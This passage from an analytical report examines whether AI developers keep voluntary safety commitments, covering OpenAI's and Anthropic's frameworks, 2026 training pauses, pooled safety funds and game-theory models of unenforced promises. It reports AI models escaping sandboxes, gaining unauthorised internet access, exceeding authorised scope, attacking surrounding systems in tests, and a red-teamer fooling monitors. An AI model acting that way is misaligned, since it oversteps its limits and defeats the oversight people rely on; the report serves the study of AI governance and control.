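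The framework contains an exception for the conduct of rivals. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements for the same kind of danger. It may do so only if

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
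- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that a rival's release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. This argument has some merit, because if another company's model will explain how to build a weapon, a refusal by OpenAI's model protects few people. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, so it can't drop its safeguards altogether.

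But the exception ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of its least careful competitor, and OpenAI itself decides whether the exception's conditions have been met. An internal group of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. An outsider could easily check only one of the three conditions, the public acknowledgement. OpenAI did not invoke the exception when it announced its decisions on Astra in August and September 2026, so nobody knows how strictly it would apply the conditions.

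Anthropic pledged in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, released in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for this condition is that if a careful company stops alone, it will fall behind and less careful ones will build the most capable models. But the condition keeps the promise when Anthropic has a large lead and pausing would be easy, and removes it in a close race, when pausing would be hard and the promise would be most likely to change what Anthropic does. Anthropic argues that its commitment to developing AI safely has not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its intentions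 may be the same, but outsiders can no longer hold it to the earlier text.

### Astra and the rule to halt development

The first real test of OpenAI's framework came in August 2026. A month earlier, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI models had escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was still developing, was not involved.

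On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to "halt further development" in this situation until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text did not contain such a standard. OpenAI then announced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights, and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them. Other work on Astra continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model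 citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the slowdown as required by the framework.

Whether this counts as halting depends on how one reads "until". OpenAI could argue that it only had to stop until it had specified the controls, and that it did so at once. On that reading, a company can comply merely by listing controls. A stricter reading would require all work on the model to stop until the controls were in place and had passed their tests. OpenAI did something in between, so "kept in part" seems the fairest description.

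Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

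OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first notice, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were now sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests tempted the models to attack the systems around them instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

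Those are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the framework sets no numerical threshold for a "sufficiently" small risk. A company that wants to release a model soon has to decide whether 91.5%, combined with other layers of protection, is enough.

### What caused the August pauses

The notice of 7 August is good evidence that a commitment mattered. It followed test results from the previous few days, not an accident with Astra, and OpenAI acted the morning after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. The company had written down the threshold more than a year earlier and cited the framework as the reason for its decision. Without a threshold, it would have had no obvious point at which to stop and announce a problem with a model that nobody outside the company had seen.

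According to OpenAI's September account, the two-week pause in reinforcement learning came after the Hugging Face incident, and its purpose was to harden the systems used for training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also links the pause to a model's escape from its sandbox. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work, but a promise that general could justify almost any decision. OpenAI would probably have paused this training after such an incident even without a framework.

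Other pressures applied to both decisions. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and several of its senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. The company also faced new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and in May it had published a separate framework explaining how its practices fitted them (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore had several reasons to be seen keeping its word when it issued the notice of 7 August. The commitment may still have mattered, because employees and regulators can cite a published threshold.

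### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again within weeks. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of its research models used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

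In the framework, OpenAI had promised only to check any evidence that its safeguards were not working as expected and to review whether they were sufficient, not to stop training. The incident therefore explains the pause better than the promise does, and it came while the Federal Trade Commission was already looking into the industry.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said the pause had "a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. OpenAI was arguing for shared standards that would also bind its rivals, so it had a reason to stress the cost.

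It is harder to tell whether the pause made OpenAI's systems safer. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they reported their findings in October.

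The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to the question of causes. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

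OpenAI had set those standards before the decision. The 2025 framework required protection against a model that acts harmfully on its own, and listed reliably following instructions as one way to show that a model is safe. In August, OpenAI had also started requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. No outside victim of GPT-6.1 Astra had come forward, so this is probably the clearest case in which a company's own standard stopped a launch.

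Commercial interests could also explain why OpenAI shelved the model. Customers do not want an agent that does things they have not authorised, and another public accident would have been very damaging after the summer's events. OpenAI also had Astra itself to sell by then, so it had less to lose by waiting. It might have shelved the model as a bad product even without a published framework. Only its internal discussions would show whether anyone argued for release and lost because of the standard.

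### Anthropic's restraint without a pledge

By August 2026 Anthropic had no unconditional pledge to pause. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's fuller announcement, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios saw this as a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

OpenAI still had a rule about halting development and paused, whereas Anthropic had dropped its pledge and saw no need to. This is weak evidence that the wording of a promise matters, because the companies were in different situations. OpenAI's models had broken out of a sandbox, while Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to outside systems after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. OpenAI also had a new model at a threshold it had defined itself.

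The contrast became less clear at the end of August, when Anthropic disclosed that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. These steps were narrower than a pause on its most capable models, so they do not contradict what the company had said two weeks earlier. Because they came after the unauthorised access, they look like a response to incidents, much like OpenAI's two-week pause.

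Anthropic later delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It said the decision was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays the news site TechCrunch. If so, neither an accident nor an unconditional pledge forced the delay. Another possible motive was to make Anthropic's case for a law slowing all companies more persuasive by slowing down itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly calling for a slower pace and presented proposals for legislation on it in late November.

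Anthropic showed restraint after withdrawing its promise, so a pledge is not necessary for restraint. But a pledge can still be useful, because without one Anthropic chose what to pause and for how long, and outsiders had no commitment to judge it by if it stopped too late or resumed too early.

### Escape clauses and rewritten rules

Few of these companies plainly broke a promise, partly because the promises left so much to their own judgment. Google could call a release experimental, OpenAI decides when a risk is "sufficiently" small and whether it has "rigorously" confirmed what a rival did, and Anthropic can judge whether its lead is significant. Some discretion is unavoidable, since nobody could have listed in 2023 the exact tests that a 2026 model should pass. But when a company interprets its own promise, the absence of a clear breach is weak evidence that it kept the promise.

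Rewriting a promise before it binds is a more serious problem, because a company can then comply fully with a promise that never constrains it. Anthropic's revision is the clearest example, and OpenAI planned for something similar. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level. That would have allowed it to replace the rule about halting development before the rule applied.

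OpenAI announced in August that it would change the framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite with Astra's approach to the threshold. The rewrite was still under way eleven days after OpenAI's first notice about Astra, so the company had to make its first decisions under the old rule. Those decisions were cautious but incomplete, and nobody could have learned anything from the rule if it had lapsed a month earlier.

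Companies have honest reasons for revising such texts, and a revision made after an accident can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. OpenAI wrote much of its framework when the dangers were theoretical, and in August it pointed to a real gap in its monitoring, which had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. The practices it described afterwards are stricter in several respects, including monitoring for every frontier model that uses tools inside the company and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

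The timing and direction of a change are therefore more informative than the fact that it happened. There is good reason for suspicion when a company loosens a rule shortly before the rule would have stopped a profitable project, and much less when it tightens a rule after learning that its safeguards had failed. Anthropic's February revision loosened a central pledge in the middle of a close race, which is hard to see as a technical update, even if one accepts the company's argument about rivals.

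OpenAI wrote in November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and gave its September pause as an example. It proposed shared limits under which companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate each time their models passed a set level of ability. A shared rule could remove the penalty for being careful, but OpenAI left open who would enforce it. Companies would also need a way to see what the others were doing.

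Perplexity, the measure OpenAI prefers for this purpose, reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Promises that depend on rivals' conduct are less dependable as a result, because for now each company mostly has to take the others' word about what they are doing.

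### Which cases become public

OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team shows that even a specific, well-publicised promise with a number in it does not necessarily bind the managers who allocate the chips. The 2026 pauses show that frontier developers can stop valuable work for days or weeks, even while competitors carry on. This is evidence against the claim that competition makes all voluntary restraint impossible. It is weaker evidence against the claim that restraint will not last, because the known pauses in training were short and OpenAI released Astra soon after declaring it Critical. As Freedman pointed out to Axios, how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside the company.

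These cases cannot show how often companies keep costly promises. Measuring that would require listing all the promises in advance, identifying every time one became costly to keep, and following each to its result. The cases here are the ones that somebody had a reason to make public. Insiders told Kahn about the missing chips anonymously, some because they feared losing their OpenAI shares. At the time, the company's exit agreements let it take back shares from former employees who criticised it. If employees in a similar case stayed silent, nobody outside the company would know that a promise had not been kept.

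Nearly all the details of the 2026 pauses come from the companies that paused, which chose when to announce them and how to explain them. A company is likely to publicise a decision that makes it look responsible, and less likely to disclose that it considered a pause and decided against it. But a developer may also drop a dangerous project because of its own rules and never tell anyone. It is difficult to say which kind of decision goes unreported more often.

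OpenAI accounts for most of the cases because it has published unusually specific commitments and reporters watch it closely. Its prominence here does not show that it is the worst at keeping promises or the best at restraint. A company that had never promised a percentage of its computing power or defined a Critical threshold could not have broken the first commitment or earned credit for the second.

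## The record of pooled funds for AI safety research

Money paid into a shared fund should be easier to check than a promise about a company's own models, because someone outside the company receives it. Developers have put money into two main pooled funds. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and researches their dangers, runs the Alignment Project. Both funds have published a fair amount about who received grants and much less about the size of each company's contribution.

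### Grants from the AI Safety Fund

The Forum announced its fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists eight initial donors: four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google), two foundations (Packard and McGovern) and two individuals (Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt). The Meridian Institute was to administer the fund, so the companies would not award grants for research on their own models.

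Meridian gave the first grants in 2024 to researchers it had approached itself, for work on ways to measure what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, only research on models already deployed was eligible.

The second round was an open competition. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), its call for proposals on cybersecurity, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Applicants had until 20 January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over managing the fund.

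The results came out on 11 December 2025, almost eleven months after the cybersecurity deadline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They share more than $5 million, an average of just over $450,000 each. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, got a grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from the outside. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting dangerous proteins that imitate known ones, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

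Some grantees may have started before December, since the Forum wrote that they "have received" the money. But eleven months is a long wait in a field where a new model can make a test obsolete, and the change of administrator probably added to the delay.

### What is left in the fund

In December 2025 the Forum said it would spend "the remaining funds" on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, without saying how much remained. If the fund took in only slightly more than $10 million and the second round cost only slightly more than $5 million, then about $5 million has to cover the first round, running costs and all future spending.

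The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page names the donors but not how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether the four companies paid equal shares or whether the philanthropic donors gave most of the money. The page mentions no further contributions, and the total was still "$10 million+" two years after the launch, which suggests that nobody has added a large sum.

Amazon and Meta also belong to the Forum, but neither is on the list of donors. They joined after the Forum's founding, and Amazon contributes to the Alignment Project, so their absence from the list may not be free riding, even though both can use the research.

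More openness is possible. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, publishes the donor, date and amount of every gift of $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists one gift of $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than twice the amount the Forum originally announced.

### The Alignment Project

The British government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists backers including Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business (AWS), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, British research agencies, and several philanthropic and investment funds.

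In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and others joined the UK's coalition, adding £12 million and raising the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £12 million, so Microsoft and the other newcomers contributed at most £6.4 million between them. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figures for Microsoft or the Canadian and Australian institutes. OpenAI's is the only cash contribution with a published amount.

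Some of the support is not cash. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also mentions computing resources from Anthropic. The government did not say whether the £5 million was part of the original £15 million. Credits help teams that need to train or test large models, which few universities can afford to do, but they can't be used to pay a mathematician's salary. They also probably cost AWS less than their face value, especially if the machines would otherwise be idle.

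*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how the institute chooses and funds projects. Applicants first send a short proposal. Reviewers judge whether it is relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to practical results, and whether the team can deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spend about four weeks improving the proposal with a researcher assigned by the institute. A panel that excludes this researcher makes the final assessment. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their progress, which protects public money but is hard on small groups without savings.

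The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average was about £450,000 each.

The UK AI Security Institute announced at the same time that applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. On its *The Alignment Project* page, it now describes a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", without giving a reason, though it still expects to offer other academic grants. A research group that had planned around the summer round would have had to find other money, which is a weakness of funds that depend on a new decision by their donors for each round.

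### Who pays external evaluators

Many of the same donors also pay for external evaluators. This funding has mattered more since the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but does not set up a fund to pay for one.

METR, the non-profit evaluator that examined OpenAI's internal systems, raised $71 million in six months, according to the Argentine news report *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (Infobae, 2026). The money supports one organisation, so it is not strictly a pooled fund, but it is the largest recent sum for this kind of work with clear rules on who may contribute. METR takes no money from the AI companies it evaluates, and its *Why donate?* extends the ban to gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction.

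METR accepts free access to models and large amounts of free usage from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, and could hardly test the models otherwise. But a company can withdraw access as easily as it can stop a payment, so METR still depends on the companies it evaluates. Its founder and several researchers also used to work for them. Infobae reports that these ties have drawn criticism and that several major donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risks.

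Alternatively, developers could pay for evaluations themselves. They create the risk and can easily afford the tests, and a company that releases more models would pay for more evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that small evaluators who depend on these contracts will find it hard to stay objective. They point to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company and overlooked signs of fraud. A rule against direct payment would not remove other conflicts of interest, since evaluators might also own shares in a developer from an earlier job there or hope to work for it later.

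Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" He thinks evaluators need a viable business model. Donors have funded METR so far, but they may lose interest, and philanthropy is unlikely to be able to pay for a thorough check of every developer indefinitely. A compulsory levy could make developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator, though nobody has introduced one.

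Funding also does not determine what an evaluator gets to see. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to working with outside assessors. If Balesni and Korbak are right, other OpenAI staff will be more careful about what they tell evaluators, even well-funded ones.

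METR may now be short of researchers rather than money. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The total of $15 million is about a fifth of what METR later raised. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, chief executive Beth Barnes has since said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money. Another $10 million might therefore do less for evaluation in the short run than it would for the Alignment Project, which turned away about forty shortlisted proposals.

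### How large the sums are

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its run-rate revenue, or what it would earn in a year at its recent pace, had passed $47 billion. That is about $5.4 million an hour.

| Recipient | Amount | Donors | Time in which Anthropic would earn as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since 2023 | Four developers and four philanthropic donors | A little under 2 hours |
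| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, or about $36 million | Governments, developers, philanthropic and investment funds | Just under 7 hours |
| METR | $71 million in six months | Philanthropic donors | About 13 hours |

The conversion from pounds uses the rate at which OpenAI converted its own contribution, $7.5 million to £5.6 million.

The AI Safety Fund, collected once from eight donors, equals about 0.02% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because revenue is not profit and Anthropic was far smaller in 2023, so the donors may have been reasonably generous at the time. But the fund has not visibly grown since, while the companies' revenues have grown enormously. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn similarly questions whether the Alignment Project can keep pace with the industry.

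A small fund can still be useful, because one good test costs little and every developer can use it. The number of proposals is a better guide than revenue to whether more money would help. The Forum's fund supported roughly one in ten proposals in its second round, and the Alignment Project supported about one in thirteen. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but the institute had judged 41 of those it turned down to be good enough for a full application.

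### What the money has produced

The best-known result of the AI Safety Fund is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed. It consists of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many of which include original photographs or microscope images. A model that answers them well could help people fix experiments that keep failing, including would-be attackers without laboratory experience who might otherwise give up. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test.

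Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, produced about 1,000 prompts on the misuse of bacteria. As of June 2025, the Forum was withholding them until reviewers had checked whether publishing them would be dangerous. SecureBio and Nemesys both received further grants in the December round.

Such tests fill a gap, since a company cannot apply a biological risk threshold in its safety framework without a way to tell when a model reaches it. But testing alone does not make a model safer. The Forum explains who may use the virology test, but does not name a company that delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard because of the results.

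A clearer example comes from outside the pooled funds. The non-profit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when someone made the same request directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, a charity that was explaining its $500,000 grant to FAR.AI for further tests, so it had reason to present the work favourably. Still, the account describes a specific fault and a specific change to the model, and the pooled funds have yet to publish evidence of that kind.

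Evaluators who work inside AI companies can also study risks that outside researchers never see. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

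The AI Safety Fund's 2024 rules limited grants to research on deployed models, so it could not have paid for that study. The rule is understandable, since few researchers can get access to other models, but it meant that the companies' pooled money could not fund research on models that the companies use internally before the public knows about them.

### Independence from the donors

Meridian's 2024 call for proposals promised that the AI Safety Fund was "independent of its funders" and that criticism of a donor would not disqualify an applicant. That promise was easier to believe while Meridian ran the fund than it is now that the Forum manages it, because the Forum's members include all four corporate donors. When the fund announced the handover, it presented the Forum's "close connection" to leading developers as an advantage.

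It may well be one, because a researcher who knows what safety teams need is more likely to produce something they will use. The grantees do not seem to have been chosen to avoid critics either, since they include FAR.AI, whose findings embarrassed Google. But donors can influence research more subtly through the choice of subject. Tests for biological and cyber risks are useful to companies that have to apply their own safety frameworks. Those companies would be much less likely to welcome a study of whether they should be building their next model at all, and such a study would not have fitted the 2024 call.

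Because a government body manages the Alignment Project, there is more distance between donors and grantees. But the project's rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria, and the guidance does not explain how much those scores count. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process. This is consistent with the rules, which allow funders to score applications but do not require them to.

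AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, received one of the grants. The application guidance gives the final assessment to a panel and does not mention a vote for the advisory board, so the grant was not necessarily improper. The institute could make this easier to confirm by publishing how it handles such cases. It also relies on AI developers for early access to the models it tests, and some of them now help fund its grant programme.

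### Additional research or relabelled spending

None of the companies has published figures showing whether its payments to either fund increased its total spending on safety research. OpenAI describes its grant as a complement to its internal alignment work and says it invests heavily in that work, but gives no amount. The dispute over its promise of 20% of its computing power showed that outsiders have no good way to check such a claim.

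The evidence is better for individual projects. OpenAI joined the Alignment Project after researchers had submitted their proposals, and says its money let the fund support more of the projects that had already been vetted. At the average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about twelve projects. If no other donor would have stepped in, the fund could not have supported those twelve without OpenAI, whatever happened to OpenAI's own budget.

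Some of the projects might have gone ahead with money from elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute runs a separate programme, the Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project. On its *Grants* page, the institute asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The five criteria for the Alignment Project do not include this condition.

Grants to researchers who are new to the subject are probably the most likely to have paid for work that would not have happened otherwise. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, received a grant to apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. Without it, they would presumably have kept doing economics, but perhaps on another topic. An organisation like SecureBio, which already specialises in these risks, could more easily have taken the same project to another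 donor.

Adding up different funds' totals also exaggerates the amount of new money. Schmidt Sciences has given to the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and METR, and the Packard Foundation has given to two of the three. A gift to one may have replaced a gift to another.

The institute could learn more about what its grants added by following the shortlisted proposals it did not fund. The grants probably added little if most of those proposals went ahead anyway, and a lot if most were abandoned. The comparison would be imperfect because the funded proposals were presumably better, and better proposals find other donors more easily. The institute already has the list of names, so the check would take little work.

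## What game theory predicts about unenforced promises and shared funds

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its promise or its payment. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists make assumptions about what companies want and know, then work out whether those companies would keep a promise that nobody enforces. Their models give very different answers, mostly because they differ in a handful of assumptions.

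### A game with five companies

The usual starting point is the linear public-goods game. Each of *n* players has *E* units of money and decides how much of it, *c*, to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor *m*, and everyone gets an equal share of it, including those who gave nothing. A player therefore ends up with

payoff = *E* − *c* + (*m*/*n*) × total contributions

where *m* is greater than 1 but smaller than *n*. Each unit in the pot is worth more than one unit to the group, but the player who gave it gets back less than one.

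Suppose five companies have 10 units each and *m* is 2. A contribution could be money for shared research, or the cost of a safeguard that protects everyone, such as delaying a risky release. Each unit a company contributes creates two units of benefit, of which that company receives 0.4.

- If all five give everything, the pot of 50 doubles to 100 and each company gets 20.
- If nobody gives, each company keeps its 10.
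- If one company keeps its money and the others give, the pot of 40 doubles to 80. The four givers get 16 each, and the free rider has 26.

A company gains 6 units by holding back, whatever the others do, because it keeps 10 units that would have returned only 4. All five therefore hold back and end up with 10 each, although they would have had 20 each if all had given. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to give makes no difference, since a company still gains 6 units by breaking it.

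Some models of AI development share this feature. In the two-company race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company gets a higher payoff in each round by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. The harm comes only later, from the risk that builds up with each unsafe round.

### Repetition and the speed of detection

Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so if one breaks a promise this year, the others may not keep theirs next year. Suppose the five companies play many rounds, and all of them give until one holds back, after which none gives again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with the current one.

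A company that keeps its promise gets 20 in every round. One that breaks it gets 26 once and 10 from then on. It gains 6 now and loses 10 in every later round, and those later losses are worth 10δ/(1 − δ) to it today. It keeps the promise if they outweigh the 6, which means that

δ ≥ (26 − 20)/(26 − 10) = 0.375.

That condition is fairly easy to meet, since a company could value the next round less than half as much as this one and still keep its word.

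The condition assumes that the others notice a breach at once. If they need *k* rounds to detect it, the company collects 26 in each of those rounds before the payoffs fall to 10, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.375.

| Rounds until the others react | Smallest δ at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.92 |

A company with a δ of 0.7 keeps its word if the others find out within two rounds and breaks it if it takes them three. Faster verification can therefore get companies to keep a promise even if they are no more patient or honest than before. It matters more when a broken promise is hard to see from outside. Anyone can see within days that a company has released a model without the report it promised, but the public learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team had not received its promised computing power only after OpenAI had disbanded the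 team.

Inspections can keep a company to its promise even if they sometimes miss a breach. If an inspector has a one-in-four chance of catching a breach in each round, detection takes four rounds on average, but the promise holds from a δ of about 0.71, compared with 0.78 when detection always takes exactly four rounds. The threshold is lower because the company might be caught straight away, and early losses weigh more than late ones. This is an argument for unannounced inspections over a fixed annual audit.

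The weight δ is lower if a company is less patient, or if it thinks the game may soon be over, for instance because one developer will pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to contribute in that round. Nobody then has a reason to contribute in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so nobody contributes at all.

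Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar effect of delay in a model closer to AI development. Two companies each choose a speed, from a full pause to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Unless that happens, each company's profit rises with its own capabilities and falls with its rival's. If new capabilities stay hidden until they are deployed, a company that speeds up can build a lead before the other responds. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead, and the harder it is for both companies to keep to a slow pace.

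### Knowing how close a rival is

Openness can increase risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which extra information usually makes disaster more likely.

Each of *n* teams has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

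Now suppose every team knows every other team's ability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team has to set its own at *s* − Δ or lower to overtake. Winning at *s* − Δ would be worth *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The second team stays behind as long as winning is worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which is true if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because the second team would overtake if the leader were any more cautious.

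A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are cannot adjust its caution to the gap between them. The chances of disaster for five teams, calculated from the paper's formulas, are as follows.

| Enmity *e* | Range of ability *μ* | No team knows any ability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |
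| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

A high *μ* means skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Armstrong and colleagues note the exception in the last row, where full information can be safer than private information because enmity and *μ* are both low. Complete ignorance is never worse than either. Having fewer teams usually helps too. With two teams instead of five, the figures in the first row fall to 5% and 19%.

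Whether it is dangerous or reassuring for AI companies to see each other's capabilities depends on the kind of race they are in, so they should not necessarily keep everything secret. If the race happens once and ends with a winner, a team that sees a rival cutting corners can only cut corners too. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a company that sees its rival speed up can respond and take away much of the advantage, which makes speeding up less attractive.

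The models also concern different kinds of information. The five companies in the public-goods game need to know whether the others kept their promise, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how capable the others are. An external evaluator could report that a developer's controls work without publishing how well its next model performs. That would speed up the detection of broken promises without telling rivals how close they are. OpenAI's proposal to compare models by perplexity would share information about capabilities, which would be useful in a long contest but risky in a short one.

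### How many companies stay in an agreement

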